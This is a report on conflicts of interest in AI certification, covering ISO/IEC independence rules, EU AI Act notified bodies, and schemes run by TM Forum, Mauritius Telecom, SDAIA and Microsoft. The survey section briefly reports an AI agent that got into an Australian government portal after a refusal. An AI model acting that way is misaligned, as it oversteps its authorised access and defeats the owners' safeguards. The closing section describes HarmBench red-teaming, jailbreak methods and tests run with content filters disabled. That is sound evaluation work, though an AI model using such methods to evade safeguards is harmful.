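# When the AI certifier is also a major deployer of AI systems

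## What certification is and what independence rules require

Mauritius Telecom, the national telecoms operator, runs a "sovereign" AI programme (one under national control) and, as Developing Telecoms reported, built the country's registry of AI models, agents and skills. It also co-chairs a group at TM Forum, a telecoms trade association, that is still writing the criteria for certifying trusted AI models in the industry. Mauritius Telecom already runs systems of the kind those criteria will cover.

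A dual-role certifier certifies or rates AI, or sets the pass criteria, and also deploys or sells AI of the same kind. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own operations or services, whether or not it built the system. Some government authorities, cloud providers and hospital groups hold both roles. There are decent reasons to allow this, since people who run AI in a live network know how it fails, and criteria from people without that experience can miss the failures that matter. But a deployer also gains or loses depending on how strict the criteria are, and AI certificates are too new to have much of a record on whether this conflict distorts them. Older industries with similar conflicts, such as credit rating, ship classification and telephone equipment, do have such a record.

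### Who does what

Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, process, service or management system meets stated requirements. A certificate's value lies in the confidence that an impartial and competent third party establishes, according to *Conformity assessment requirements for bodies certifying products processes and services*, a summary from the British standards body BSI.

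A third-party assessment is done by a body independent of both the supplier and the user. In a first-party assessment, the supplier checks its own work. This becomes self-certification if the supplier then declares that the work meets the requirements, or if its own staff approve it. In a second-party assessment, the checker has a user's interest, as when a hospital tests diagnostic software before buying it.

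There is nothing wrong with a deployer testing AI for its own purposes. This is ordinary second-party assessment, and it is often very good because the deployer will suffer if the system breaks. The problem starts when the deployer issues the result as a certificate and other buyers take it for an independent body's assessment. If the deployer also sells the system, the certificate is a supplier's assessment of its own product.

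Several organisations are usually involved in issuing one certificate. Suppose a company sells software that predicts faults in a telephone network. A standards body or trade association writes the criteria, a laboratory or inspector tests the software, and a certification body reviews the results and decides whether to certify it. An accreditation body may already have examined the certification body. Accreditation is formal recognition by an authoritative body that a certifier is competent and impartial, and it does not cover the software. The software company pays for the certification, normally directly to the certification body.

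One organisation can hold several of these jobs. Even an organisation that holds only one can shape the result. For example, whoever writes the criteria can determine who passes before any laboratory starts testing.

### Three conflicts of interest

The most familiar conflict is the fee conflict, in which the party being assessed pays the certifier. This gives the certifier an incentive to be lenient, since a customer who fails can take the next job to an easier certifier. Credit rating agencies, which are paid by the issuers they rate, are the standard example.

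The usual defence of such arrangements is that a certifier has a reputation to protect. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher 2026) sets out this argument, which lawyers and economists developed for auditors and other "gatekeepers", private parties who can block misconduct by refusing to vouch for a client. Because a gatekeeper serves many clients, its reputation across all of them is worth more than it could earn by shielding one. Let F be the income a certifier would lose by failing a client, R the value of its reputation, and p the chance that outsiders trace a bad certificate back to it. Honesty is the more profitable choice as long as pR is greater than F.

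Each objection that Langenbucher collects concerns one of those terms. Markets often cannot observe a gatekeeper's failure afterwards, so p is small. One client's fees can grow until F outweighs everything else, and this risk is greatest where the gatekeeper earns its money from consulting. For a firm near the end of its life, or an employee about to leave, R is small. For AI, the weak term is probably p, because when a certified model misbehaves a year later, after updates and a change of use, it will be hard to show that the certifier should have caught the problem.

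A certifier has an ownership or own-use conflict when it, its owner or a sister company uses, sells or has invested in what is being assessed, even if no fee is involved. This conflict predicts leniency towards oneself and one's suppliers. An operator that has built its network around one vendor's model would, if it failed that model, have to replace it, explain itself to its regulator and admit to a bad purchase. The same interest can have an earlier and less visible effect, through criteria that happen to match what the operator's systems already do. A deployer does have a real motive to find faults, since it lives with the consequences, but it can act on that motive privately and has no reason to publish bad news about a system it has already installed.

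In a competitor conflict, the certifier competes with the party it assesses and gains if that party fails or is delayed. It is therefore likely to treat rivals harshly. It does not have to refuse certification, because six more months of questions may serve it just as well, and meanwhile it can read a rival's technical files. European law on telephone equipment addressed this conflict by taking the power of approval away from network operators that sold their own equipment.

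A certifier can have all three conflicts at once. Its average pass rate is then of little use for detecting bias, because the average can look normal even though suppliers may pass easily while rivals wait. Comparing how the certifier treats similar products from parties in whom it has different interests is more informative.

Rule-makers have two broad remedies. Internal separation keeps an organisation's certifying and commercial units apart through reporting lines, staffing and information barriers. Structural separation moves certification to a different organisation with different owners or controllers.

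### The ISO standards

ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, jointly publish the requirements that accreditation bodies use to assess certifiers. A certifier that never seeks accreditation can ignore these requirements unless a law, a contract or a certification scheme's rules oblige it to follow them.

ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services. The important clause for a deployer is 4.2.6. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist* (2021), a working document from an accreditation body, sets out its wording line by line. The clause binds the certification body, every other part of the same legal entity and any entity under its control. None of them may design, manufacture, install, distribute or maintain a product that the body certifies. They also may not design, implement, operate or maintain a process it certifies, or design, implement, provide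 or maintain a service it certifies.

Clause 4.2.6 lists operators among those who may not certify a process, but its list for products does not include buyers, owners or users. A telecoms company that licenses a fault-prediction model therefore may not certify its own fault-prediction process, but the clause does not stop it from certifying the vendor's model as a product. The ban does apply if the company also maintains the model, as a deployer that fine-tunes and updates one arguably does. The clause also does not stop an AI developer from certifying a rival's product, because the ban covers only those who make or maintain the certified product itself. Whether a deployer may act as certifier can therefore depend on whether the scheme describes its object as a product or a process, which for AI is often a matter of preference.

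Broader clauses in the same standard catch some of what 4.2.6 misses:

- **General duty.** The body must identify risks to its impartiality on an ongoing basis, including those from its relationships, and must be able to show how it eliminates or minimises them (4.2.3 and 4.2.4). The text adds that a relationship does not necessarily create a risk.
- **Related companies.** Where a separate but related company makes or offers the product, neither side's staff may cross over. The certifier's managers and decision-makers stay out of the related company's activities, and that company's staff stay out of the certifier's management, reviews and decisions (4.2.8).
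- **Access.** The body must serve all applicants within its scope and may not use its procedures to impede them (4.4). This is the nearest thing to a rule against harshness towards rivals.
- **Outside voices.** A mechanism with balanced representation of interested parties must advise on impartiality. If top management ignores its input, it may go to the authorities or the accreditation body (5.2).

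How strict these clauses are in practice depends on the accreditation assessor. One assessor might refuse to accredit a certifier that runs the product in its own network, while another might accept a well-written risk register as a sufficient safeguard. The standard also binds only certification bodies, so it does not cover an industry group that writes the criteria but leaves testing and certification decisions to others.

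All of this comes from the 2012 edition. The German standards institute DIN published the final draft of a successor in August 2026 and took public comments until 28 October, so the lists in 4.2.6 may change (DIN, 2026).

ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, deals directly with use and ownership. Its 2012 edition sorted inspection bodies into three types. Type A was independent of everyone with a stake in the item inspected. Type B was an in-house unit that inspected only for its parent organisation. Type C could belong to an organisation that made, used or maintained the items and could still sell inspections to outsiders, if it had internal safeguards. UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition* records that a new edition came out on 27 March 2026 and that accredited bodies have three years to move to it. The new edition has only two classes, Type A and Type non-A, so descriptions of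 AI assurance that still refer to A, B and C are out of date.

*ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), from Australia's accreditation body, NATA, reproduces the new conditions. A Type A body and its staff may not take part in the design, manufacture, supply, installation, purchase, ownership, use or maintenance of the item they inspect "or similar competitive items". The ban also covers the legal entity to which the body belongs, and any separate company that could influence an inspection through common owners, shared board appointees, a shared line of management or a contract. Common ownership is acceptable only where the owners cannot influence an inspection.

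Under ISO/IEC 17065, a deployer can argue that it is certifying somebody else's product. That argument fails under the Type A conditions because they also exclude users of competitive items, and an operator that runs one vendor's network AI is using items that compete with every other vendor's. Mauritius Telecom therefore could not be a Type A inspector of telecoms AI, and neither could any other large operator that has deployed such systems.

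A body that uses what it inspects could be Type non-A. A non-A body needs only internal separation. It must have safeguards that segregate responsibility for inspection from responsibility for other activities, and the same person must not both inspect an item and design, make, supply, install, service or maintain it. This same-person rule does not mention purchase, ownership or use, and a scheme can waive it if the results do not suffer. UKAS describes the independence requirements of the new edition as strengthened, but for a body that uses what it inspects, the change looks more like a simplification that loses a distinction. The old labels separated in-house inspectors from those that sold inspections to the public, while "non-A" covers both. The standard lets each scheme decide whether to require Type A, so the practical test for any AI scheme that relies on the standard is whether it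 does.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is the only one of these standards specific to AI. It sets requirements for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. Certification covers these policies and procedures and does not show that any particular model works.

NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a form from India's accreditation board, lists impartiality rules from two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management-system certifiers, forbids them to offer management-system consultancy. It also forbids them to certify a client when the relationship poses an unacceptable threat to impartiality, such as when a parent company certifies its wholly owned subsidiary. ISO/IEC 42006 adds that certifiers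 may not advise their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. They also may not recommend specific AI systems or solutions to these clients, carry out their internal audits, or rename an audit as an "inspection" or an "assessment". They may still offer public training courses with generic content and make preliminary visits to determine the scope of the audit and the client's readiness.

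These rules are a sensible guard against a certifier auditing its own advice, but they do little about a certifier that has its own AI. None of the AI-specific clauses on conflicts mentions a body that deploys or sells AI. If a cloud company sold a client its models and then audited the client's AI governance, an assessor would have to rely on the general duty to identify and treat threats to impartiality. That duty names ownership and finances as possible sources of threat, so the assessor would have some grounds for questioning the arrangement.

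### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, legally requires one group of assessors, called notified bodies, to be independent. EU member states designate these bodies to carry out the third-party assessments that EU product law requires. Under Article 31(4), a notified body must be independent of the provider whose high-risk AI system it assesses, of any other operator with an economic interest in that system, and of the provider's competitors. The Act counts deployers as operators. Article 31(4) therefore covers both the own-use conflict and the competitor conflict, while ISO/IEC 17065 covers them only in part.

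The paragraph makes an exception for assessed systems that are necessary for a notified body's own operations, and for personal use by its people. Some exception is unavoidable, since a test house that assesses face-recognition systems may have one on its front door. But "necessary for its operations" covers far more use at a company that runs a national network than at a laboratory, so the exception, read alone, could let a very large deployer through. Article 31(5) narrows it by barring the body, its top management and its assessors from direct involvement in the design, development, marketing or use of high-risk AI systems. The two paragraphs are hard to reconcile, since one permits a kind of use and the other forbids use. The most natural reading is that use as a line of business disqualifies a body and incidental use does not. A national authority deciding on a designation would have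 to draw that line itself.

The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left Article 31 unchanged but moved the dates for the requirements on high-risk systems. These will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that already fall under EU safety law. Article 31 has applied since August 2025, so the independence rules took effect well before the obligations that would require anyone to use a notified body. In the meantime, bodies already notified under the product laws may assess high-risk AI if the authorities checked them against Article 31(4) and certain other paragraphs when notifying them. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

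One amendment reduces the fee conflict for what will be a small number of systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those inside very large online platforms. The Commission's AI Office becomes responsible for any third-party assessment that the Act requires for these systems. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body and can withdraw it at once if the body performs badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly, but because it doesn't choose the body, it loses its main source of influence, the threat to go elsewhere.

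Article 31 does not apply to most AI. It doesn't cover voluntary labels, so an industry certificate, a cloud provider's trust badge or a hospital group's rating of diagnostic tools can come from a body that meets none of the requirements in Article 31(4). The larger gap is within the high-risk category. Annex III covers biometrics and AI in critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and the courts. A recital of the amending regulation confirms that, of these, only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies. Providers of the other systems certify themselves by following an internal assessment procedure and signing a declaration. Even a biometrics provider can do this if it applies harmonised European standards in full. For AI inside regulated products, the assessment route depends on the sectoral law. Where that law allows a manufacturer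 to rely on harmonised standards without an outside assessor, the Omnibus confirms that adding AI does not remove the option.

The strictest independence rule in this field governs the smallest share of assessments, as telecoms shows. An AI system that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure is high-risk, but its provider assesses it without an outside body. If the operator built the system in-house, the same company is lawfully its provider, deployer and assessor. Much network AI may not count as high-risk at all, because under the amended text a system used solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation, in aspects unrelated to safety, is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

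### Proposals for AI auditors

Two proposals from 2026 address part of that gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers companies whose general-purpose AI systems are no more than a year behind the state of the art. It proposes that third parties verify these companies' safety and security claims using deep access to non-public information, including how the companies deploy AI internally. At the time, such access came through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely saw, and the developer could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

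To protect their independence, auditors would have to disclose financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and people moving between industry and audit roles would observe a cooling-off period. The paper also calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, for an accreditation programme, and for an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms. Several of the authors work at organisations that assess AI, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which would presumably get more business if the proposals were adopted. That is no reason to dismiss the proposals, most of which would constrain those same organisations. But the specific measures concentrate on fees and careers. An auditor that was also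 one of the developer's biggest customers would have to disclose this, and the paper's general demand for freedom from commercial influence might exclude it, but no specific rule would.

Langenbucher considers a wider group of gatekeepers, made up of established audit firms, new specialist companies and publicly accredited bodies that check compliance with AI law. She argues against applying the strict liability that some scholars want for financial gatekeepers, and prefers rules that apply in advance. Gatekeepers would face accreditation and independence requirements modelled on those for the EU's notified bodies. Their clients would have a structure like a company's audit committee, with the mix of skills needed to understand an AI review. She would add public disclosure of testing methods and standards. Since Article 31(4) is part of the model, her gatekeepers would have to be independent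 of competitors and of deployers with a stake. The exception for systems a body needs for its own work would presumably apply to them too.

That exception will matter more for AI than it did for lifts or toys. Brundage and colleagues recommend automating audit procedures wherever feasible, and suggest using AI to summarize material too sensitive for the auditor to see directly. NATA's text of the new inspection standard lists artificial intelligence among the technologies an inspection body may use, but the Type A conditions forbid that body to use anything similar to and competing with what it inspects. Read literally, those conditions would bar a Type A inspector of language models from using a language model to write up its findings. Few AI auditors could work under that reading for long, so a workable rule has to distinguish an auditor that uses AI as a tool from an operator whose business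 depends on the systems it certifies. None of these texts yet gives a threshold for that distinction.

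## State telecoms and government authorities that certify AI

Mauritius Telecom would count as an operator under any such threshold, because AI is becoming a large part of its business. In Mauritius Times' *AI will not become an economic pillar because we declare it* (2026), the company's chief executive, Veemal Gungadin, described a sovereign AI platform for businesses called mytGPT, a sovereign cloud and new clusters of graphics processors. TechAfrica News (2026) reported that in January 2026 the company also began piloting an education version of mytGPT in Mauritian classrooms, with education ministry officials at the launch.

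Mauritius Telecom needs its AI products to sell. In Le Mauricien's *Veemal Gungadin, CEO de Mauritius Telecom* (2026), Gungadin said that fixed-line income was falling and listed AI among possible new sources of revenue. The company has committed more than Rs 1 billion to AI infrastructure over the next few years and offers its applications to companies and public institutions.

The state controls Mauritius Telecom. According to Mobile World Live's *Orange looks to sell stake in Mauritian asset*, state bodies hold 59% of the shares, the French operator Orange holds 40%, and employees and pensioners hold the rest. Mauritius Telecom's *Shareholders* lists the state bodies as the government, SBM Holdings (the parent of the State Bank of Mauritius) and the National Pensions Fund. Orange was reportedly considering a sale in 2024, but allAfrica's *L'équipe dirigeante d'Orange Middle East & Africa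 en visite à Mauritius Telecom* (2026) reports that Orange's Middle East and Africa management visited the company in July 2026 and reaffirmed the partnership. The government has also made AI a pillar of its economic policy, so if the operator's AI did badly in a certification, the state would lose some credibility as well as money.

### What Mauritius Telecom does and does not certify

The group that Mauritius Telecom co-chairs works on "model as a service" (MODaaS), a shared way for telecoms companies to source, govern, use and measure AI models. In July 2026, TM Forum announced that the group would define controls and conformance criteria for a model's life cycle, monitoring, security, costs and charging by the token. Suppliers meter the use of a model in tokens, which are units of text.

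Mauritius Telecom helps write the criteria but issues no certificates, and the framework under which anyone could issue them is unfinished. TM Forum's announcement does not name an assessor, a decision-maker or an appeal body. Unlike Belgium's state telephone operator, which once had the power to approve equipment that competed with its own, Mauritius Telecom cannot decide anyone's application. It does have an early and prominent say in what passing will mean.

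That say could still benefit the company considerably. Gungadin described the company's ambition as shaping a framework for the whole industry while showing how a sovereign AI platform can support it, with the company's own platform as the example. If the final criteria gave credit for keeping data under national jurisdiction, a national operator would easily qualify, while a foreign cloud company would have to build a local site. There may be good reasons for such a criterion, and there is no evidence that the group plans one, but a co-chair with a sovereign cloud to sell is badly placed to judge whether to include it.

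TM Forum has invited other operators, suppliers and the large cloud companies to join the work, which should make it harder for one operator to tailor the criteria to itself. Their involvement protects less against criteria that suit all of them. Customers and regulators, who would want a stricter test, are not among the invited groups unless they count as "ecosystem players".

The Mauritius AI Registry is a separate directory of AI resources suited to local law, languages and school curricula. Gungadin called it a "trust registry", but he described its purpose as making AI resources visible, identifiable and easy to find, and each provider remains responsible for running its own product. A school or small business could easily mistake a listing for a certificate, especially when the national operator runs the site.

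### TM Forum and its certificates

TM Forum is an alliance of more than 800 organisations, including operators, equipment makers, cloud companies and consultancies. According to TM Forum's *Annual Meeting of Members 2025* (2025), the 13 candidates for its board that September included executives from the operators BT, China Mobile, Orange, Verizon and Telefónica, and from the suppliers Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei. None came from a regulator or a consumer group. The members approved all 13 unanimously, with about 30 votes. Orange, which has an executive on the board, also owns 40% of the company that co-chairs the MODaaS group.

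TM Forum already certifies products against its technical frameworks and software interfaces, and TM Forum's standard contract for this service sets out the procedure:

- The company pays, assesses its own product and submits the evidence.
- A TM Forum expert, who may have advised the company on the content of its submission, reviews the evidence and sets the score. A second expert, working part-time on the case, checks the first one's objectivity.
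- TM Forum's conformance team makes the final decision.
- A company that dislikes its result can keep it unpublished, but then it may not use the conformance mark.
- The certificate is permanent for the product assessed. If TM Forum withdraws the mark for misuse, the company can appeal to TM Forum's own executives.

The contract states that TM Forum has "conducted no independent testing of the product" and describes the service as ratifying the company's self-assessment. It also requires the company to cover TM Forum's losses if someone who relied on the certificate brings a claim. In this report's terms, this is a first-party assessment followed by a review of the documents.

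This kind of certification may be good enough for software interfaces. A buyer who connects two systems will soon find out whether the interface follows the specification, so outsiders are fairly likely to trace a bad certificate back to its source. It is much less suited to AI governance, because a buyer cannot test a supplier's oversight procedures by connecting two systems. Companies can also suppress poor results, so the public list contains only results they were willing to show, and nobody can work out a failure rate from it.

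TM Forum's scheme for network automation is closer to AI. It grades parts of a network by how much they run themselves. At Level 4, AI-driven systems do most of the managing. Operators first rate themselves with a TM Forum tool. Since 2025 they have also been able to submit those ratings to a validation service, which TM Forum said turns the results into an "independently audited" benchmark. The announcement names no auditor outside TM Forum. Only evaluators who have completed TM Forum's training may carry out assessments and submit them for validation, and the 13 companies that had put staff through the training were all TM Forum members. One was IBM, which advises operators on automation.

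TDC NET of Denmark was the first operator to obtain a formal Level 4 validation, for energy efficiency in its radio network. It worked on the project with Ericsson, and an Ericsson executive joined TM Forum's board a few months later. Such overlap is routine in a members' body and is not evidence that the rating was wrong. But the validation has commercial value, since by IBM's count only 6% of operators said they had Level 4 networks. Everyone named in the announcement stood to gain from a pass.

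### The certification with Accenture

In October 2026 TM Forum and Accenture, a consultancy and IT services company, announced Trustworthy AI Governance Certification. Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture* described a multi-year deal to benchmark how telecoms companies govern AI, including AI agents that interact with one another. TeleSemana's *TM Forum y Accenture preparan una certificación de gobernanza de IA* (2026) explained that the certificate will assess the organisation more than the performance of any model. It will cover the maturity of an operator's governance, how prepared its staff are and who is accountable for what its systems do. An applicant might have to document who authorised an automated decision, which controls applied, and what evidence remains after several agents have exchanged information or acted.

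The certification is still in development and has no launch date. Accenture and TM Forum will develop it together, and operators, suppliers, cloud companies and consultancies will contribute use cases and help define and validate the framework. TeleSemana does not name an assessor, so it is unclear whether Accenture will also apply the criteria it helps to write. TeleSemana also does not mention a fee or an appeal procedure.

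Accenture advises and supplies firms that could apply. BT's business division works with it on deploying AI, according to TelecomTV. Arnab Chakraborty, Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, sits on the TM Forum board that directs work on AI and data. When TM Forum announced his appointment, it said he was also co-chief executive of a joint venture between Accenture and Telstra, the Australian operator, to speed up Telstra's use of data and AI. Accenture's Kathleen O'Reilly is vice-chair of TM Forum's main board and chairs its finance committee.

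If Telstra, for example, applied for the certificate, its governance of AI that Accenture helped introduce would be assessed against criteria that Accenture also helped write. The two companies have already helped develop the first projects in TM Forum's "AI-Native Blueprint", including MODaaS, alongside Google, Huawei, AT&T and Verizon (TechAfrica News, 2026). TM Forum and Accenture also intend the certification framework to reveal gaps in an operator's controls and guide its spending on training and technology, both of which Accenture sells. TM Forum still has time to bar Accenture from taking part in assessments of its own clients, which would solve part of the problem.

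### The survey behind the certificates

There is a need for better evidence about AI in networks. In *Autonomous networks are one thing*, Pearce (2026) points to recent incidents in which AI agents took unexpected actions, including one that got into an Australian government portal after the system refused its first request. An operator that hands network decisions to agents needs to be able to prove what they did and whether they stayed within their limits.

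TM Forum's main statistic on this comes from a survey it ran with IBM's research institute. Newman's *Why trust and assurance are key to AI success* reports that the survey covered AI decision-makers in 130 operators. Of these, 72% were confident their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% of all the operators could produce evidence an outsider could review. That is about 18 companies if each operator counts once.

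These figures describe records, so the gap includes operators with poor records whether their systems are safe or dangerous. The figures are also self-reported. The 14% is more believable than the 72%, because few executives would invent a shortage of evidence, though even 14% may be too high. Both sponsors could profit from operators in the gap, TM Forum by selling certificates and IBM by selling consulting.

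In the same survey, operators did not seem to be deploying AI faster than they could set up governance for it, so they mainly lack proof of that governance. Rakhee Chachra, IBM's research lead, said the survey also linked regulation to a stronger approach to AI risk. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that an industry certificate is the best way to close the gap.

In a June 2026 white paper, TM Forum found that 77% of its operators had identified a commercial opportunity in sovereign AI. *Governance and assurance key to telco sovereign AI success* (Le Maistre, 2026) reports that TM Forum advised them to make money from "trust and compliance" by providing the governance and assurance that sovereign AI requires. An operator that followed this advice while helping to set the certification criteria would be helping to define the services it sold.

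### Saudi Arabia's data authority

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) holds more of these roles than any telecoms body. It writes the country's policies and standards for data and AI, and it has a government cloud, Deem, and its own Arabic language model. It also gives what it calls accreditation to companies that provide AI services. This counts as certification in this report because SDAIA is vouching for AI providers rather than for certifiers.

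According to Zawya's text of the launch statement, companies apply through SDAIA's National Data Governance Platform, which contains tools for assessing products and services. They can earn one of five tags, from "conscious" through "adoptive", "committed" and "reliable" to "pioneer", and may then receive a certificate. The tags last one year and reflect how mature a company's practices are against SDAIA's AI ethics principles. The expiry date is an improvement on TM Forum's permanent certificates, since an AI product can change a great deal in a year.

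The statement does not explain what evidence each tag requires or whether SDAIA's staff check the answers a company enters, so self-assessment might be enough for some tags. The statement does not mention fees or appeals either.

Middle East AI News' *SDAIA certifies 40 AI Service Providers in Saudi Arabia* reports that SDAIA awarded certificates to 40 companies and other entities less than seven days after it announced the scheme, and calls the accreditation "not a complicated process". (Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA's National Data Management Office Director Awards AI Service Provider Accreditation Certificates* gives the number as over 40 in its headline and 40 in its text.) Some of the companies had presumably gone through the assessment before the certificate existed, since Alriyadh Daily mentions that "early adopters of AI badges" spoke at the same event. Otherwise, SDAIA would have made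 nearly six awards a day, with little time to examine each recipient's AI. The speed is a reason to ask what the review consisted of, but it does not prove that the review lacked substance.

Refusals would be more informative than awards. Neither report of the awards gives the number of applicants or the tag each winner received, and neither mentions a rejection. SDAIA may seldom need to refuse anyone, because a weak applicant can take a low tag among the five available. A buyer would then have to rely on the tag instead of the certificate.

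The published names include Elm, Lucidya, Mozn, Quant and SCAI. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owned SCAI and held a majority of Elm. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the fund and SDAIA's board, which is an ownership conflict at the top of both organizations, even if the officials who reviewed the applications never thought about it. It is harder to tell from five names whether any of the 40 also supplies SDAIA's cloud or language model.

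SDAIA has some separation between regulation and operations, but only internally. The director of its regulatory arm, the National Data Management Office, presented the certificates, while a different unit, the National Information Center, runs much of the government's data infrastructure. Both units answer to the same board.

SDAIA has a further motive for leniency that does not depend on fees or shares. It is responsible for developing the AI sector as well as regulating it, and the launch statement presents the certificate as support for the Kingdom's leadership in responsible AI. Forty certificates in a week serve that aim better than four would, and a short list would be a disappointing result for SDAIA's own policy.

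### Outside certifiers

In Korea, the certifier is separate from the organisation that runs the AI, whereas SDAIA fills both roles in its own scheme. In May 2026 the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) awarded the first AI governance certificate under its AI trust scheme to the government of Gyeonggi Province, which runs the AI. DigitalToday reports that TTA examined decision-making, the use of data, organisational culture, legal compliance and risk management.

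TTA took its criteria from ISO/IEC 38507, an international standard on how organisations should govern their use of AI, so neither TTA nor the province could write them to suit itself. But the standard offers guidance and does not set pass marks, so TTA had to decide what would count as meeting it. TTA is also an association whose members include Korean network operators and manufacturers, which gives it some of TM Forum's difficulty whenever one of them applies. Its chairman promised to help public bodies and companies build AI management systems that meet international standards, and a certifier may find it awkward to fail applicants it has helped to prepare.

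Operators can also get certified by outside bodies, as SK Telecom in Korea and Telekom Malaysia did for AI. Middle East AI News noted that SDAIA has an ISO AI certification of its own. Mauritius Telecom advertises a Tier IV rating for its data centre, the top grade on a scale that belongs to the Uptime Institute, an outside organisation. Such certificates usually leave the fee conflict in place, but they remove the own-use conflict if the certifier has no stake in the operator or its AI.

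The table sets out who does what in each scheme. A dash means that the announcement does not settle the point.

| Scheme | Conflicting role | Writes criteria | Assesses | Decides | Pays | Hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODaaS framework (unfinished) | Mauritius Telecom, the co-chair, runs and sells AI services | TM Forum members | – | – | – | – |
| TM Forum product conformance | Members sell the products or use them | TM Forum and its members | The company, then a TM Forum expert | TM Forum's conformance team | The company | TM Forum's executives, if it withdraws the mark |
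| TM Forum network automation levels | Members run the networks and supply the evaluators | TM Forum and its members | Evaluators with TM Forum training | TM Forum | – | – |
| Trustworthy AI Governance Certification (unfinished) | Accenture sells AI services to operators | TM Forum, Accenture and members | – | – | – | – |
| SDAIA accreditation | SDAIA has its own cloud and language model | SDAIA | SDAIA's online platform | SDAIA | – | – |
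| TTA governance certificate | Members include operators and manufacturers | ISO and IEC, as TTA applies them | TTA | TTA | – | – |

### The case for letting deployers certify

Expertise is the best argument for the dual role, and the Mauritian school project is a decent illustration. Developing Telecoms' *Mauritius Telecom AI learning lead to national AI registry* (2026) describes how the operator piloted a learning tool on the island of Rodrigues that let pupils study in Mauritian Creole. The company first intended it as a personal tutor. Parents and teachers questioned this, and the company came to see a risk that children would rely on the tool to think for them before they had learned to think for themselves. It had no firm answer, so it turned the tool into an aid for teachers, who could use it to set tests, follow pupils' progress and correct their work.

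A committee that had never put AI in a classroom could easily write criteria on privacy and accuracy and miss that risk. A foreign certifier would also struggle to judge a tutor that speaks Creole. But the parents and teachers raised the problem, and they had no product to sell. The story is a reason to bring a deployer's experience into the criteria, and at least as strong a reason to give users a place in the group.

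Newman argues that the usual approach to compliance, in which a company's auditors attest that it follows the rules, will not work for autonomous systems. Operators will have to monitor them continuously and generate evidence while the systems run. Only the operator can build that monitoring into its network, and an outsider who visits once a year would see very little. But the operator does not also have to decide whether the evidence is good enough. It could give its logs to an outside assessor, let the assessor choose which incidents to examine, and leave someone else to set the pass mark.

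Independent certification is harder to arrange in small countries. Mauritius has about 1.3 million people, so a specialist AI certifier there would have few clients, and Mauritius Telecom would be by far the largest. The certifier would soon depend on the operator's fees, so even if it were nominally independent, it might be no freer than a unit inside the operator. The operator's size was useful for the registry, which it quickly took from a proof of concept to a national service and released as open source. For certification, it is more promising to share a certifier with other countries and add local experts on language, law and schools. That costs more and takes longer, which is a fair argument for using the operator's own staff in the meantime, provided nobody presents their verdict as independent.

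None of these records can show whether a certificate was wrong. MODaaS and the Accenture scheme have produced no certificates to check. To check SDAIA's 40 awards and TM Forum's Level 4 validation, someone with no stake in the result would have to repeat the assessments, or follow the certified systems long enough to compare their failures with those of systems that were refused certification or never submitted for it. SDAIA could start by publishing the number of applicants, the tag each one received and the evidence for it.

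## Cloud providers and hospital groups that rate AI products

Outsiders would need SDAIA's cooperation to check its awards. Microsoft's safety leaderboard is easier to check, because it ranks AI models by their scores on public tests. Microsoft launched it in June 2025 on Foundry, the part of its Azure cloud where customers compare, rent and run AI models.

Microsoft sells the models it ranks on its leaderboard, including some it trained itself. Others come from OpenAI, in which it had invested about $14 billion, and from OpenAI's competitors, including xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Sarah Bird, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, wanted customers to be able to "directly shop and understand" the models, according to Verdict (2025), which summarised a Financial Times report. The leaderboard has no pass mark, so it is a rating and not a certificate, but a bank choosing a chatbot may well rely on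 it as it would on a certificate.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI gives it a reason to rank OpenAI's models above their rivals. But it also earns money whichever model a customer rents, so it gains less from favouritism than a company that sells only its own models. It may gain more if every model on the list looks safe, since a customer who finds them all alarming might not rent one. Comparing how Microsoft treats different suppliers could reveal favouritism, but not a test that was too easy for everyone.

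### How Microsoft scores safety

The overall safety ranking is based on one benchmark, HarmBench, a public set of prompts that ask for harmful content, such as disinformation, harassment, copyrighted text, and help with cybercrime or chemical weapons. Microsoft sends the prompts to a model and uses HarmBench's evaluators to judge the replies. The attack success rate is the share of prompts that produce a harmful reply, so a lower rate means a safer model. At the launch, *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) explained that Microsoft calculates this rate for three groups of prompts (standard harms, harms that depend on context, and copyright violations) and then combines the results.

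The word "attack" is misleading, because Microsoft sends the prompts unmodified, without jailbreaks (wording or persuasion that gets a model to ignore its safety training). The original HarmBench evaluation applies 16 attack methods to its prompts, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*. Microsoft also switches off Foundry's content filters for this test. The score therefore measures how often the model refuses a plain request without those filters. This is useful, but it is a poor measure of how well the model would resist someone determined to misuse it.

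Two other benchmarks have their own leaderboards and do not count towards the overall safety ranking. ToxiGen tests whether a model, again with the filters off, can tell toxic statements about 13 minority groups from harmless ones. The result is an F1 score, which penalises both missed toxic statements and false alarms. Enkrypt AI's *Why LLM Safety Leaderboards Matter* (2025) pointed out that a model could do well at this and still write toxic text itself.

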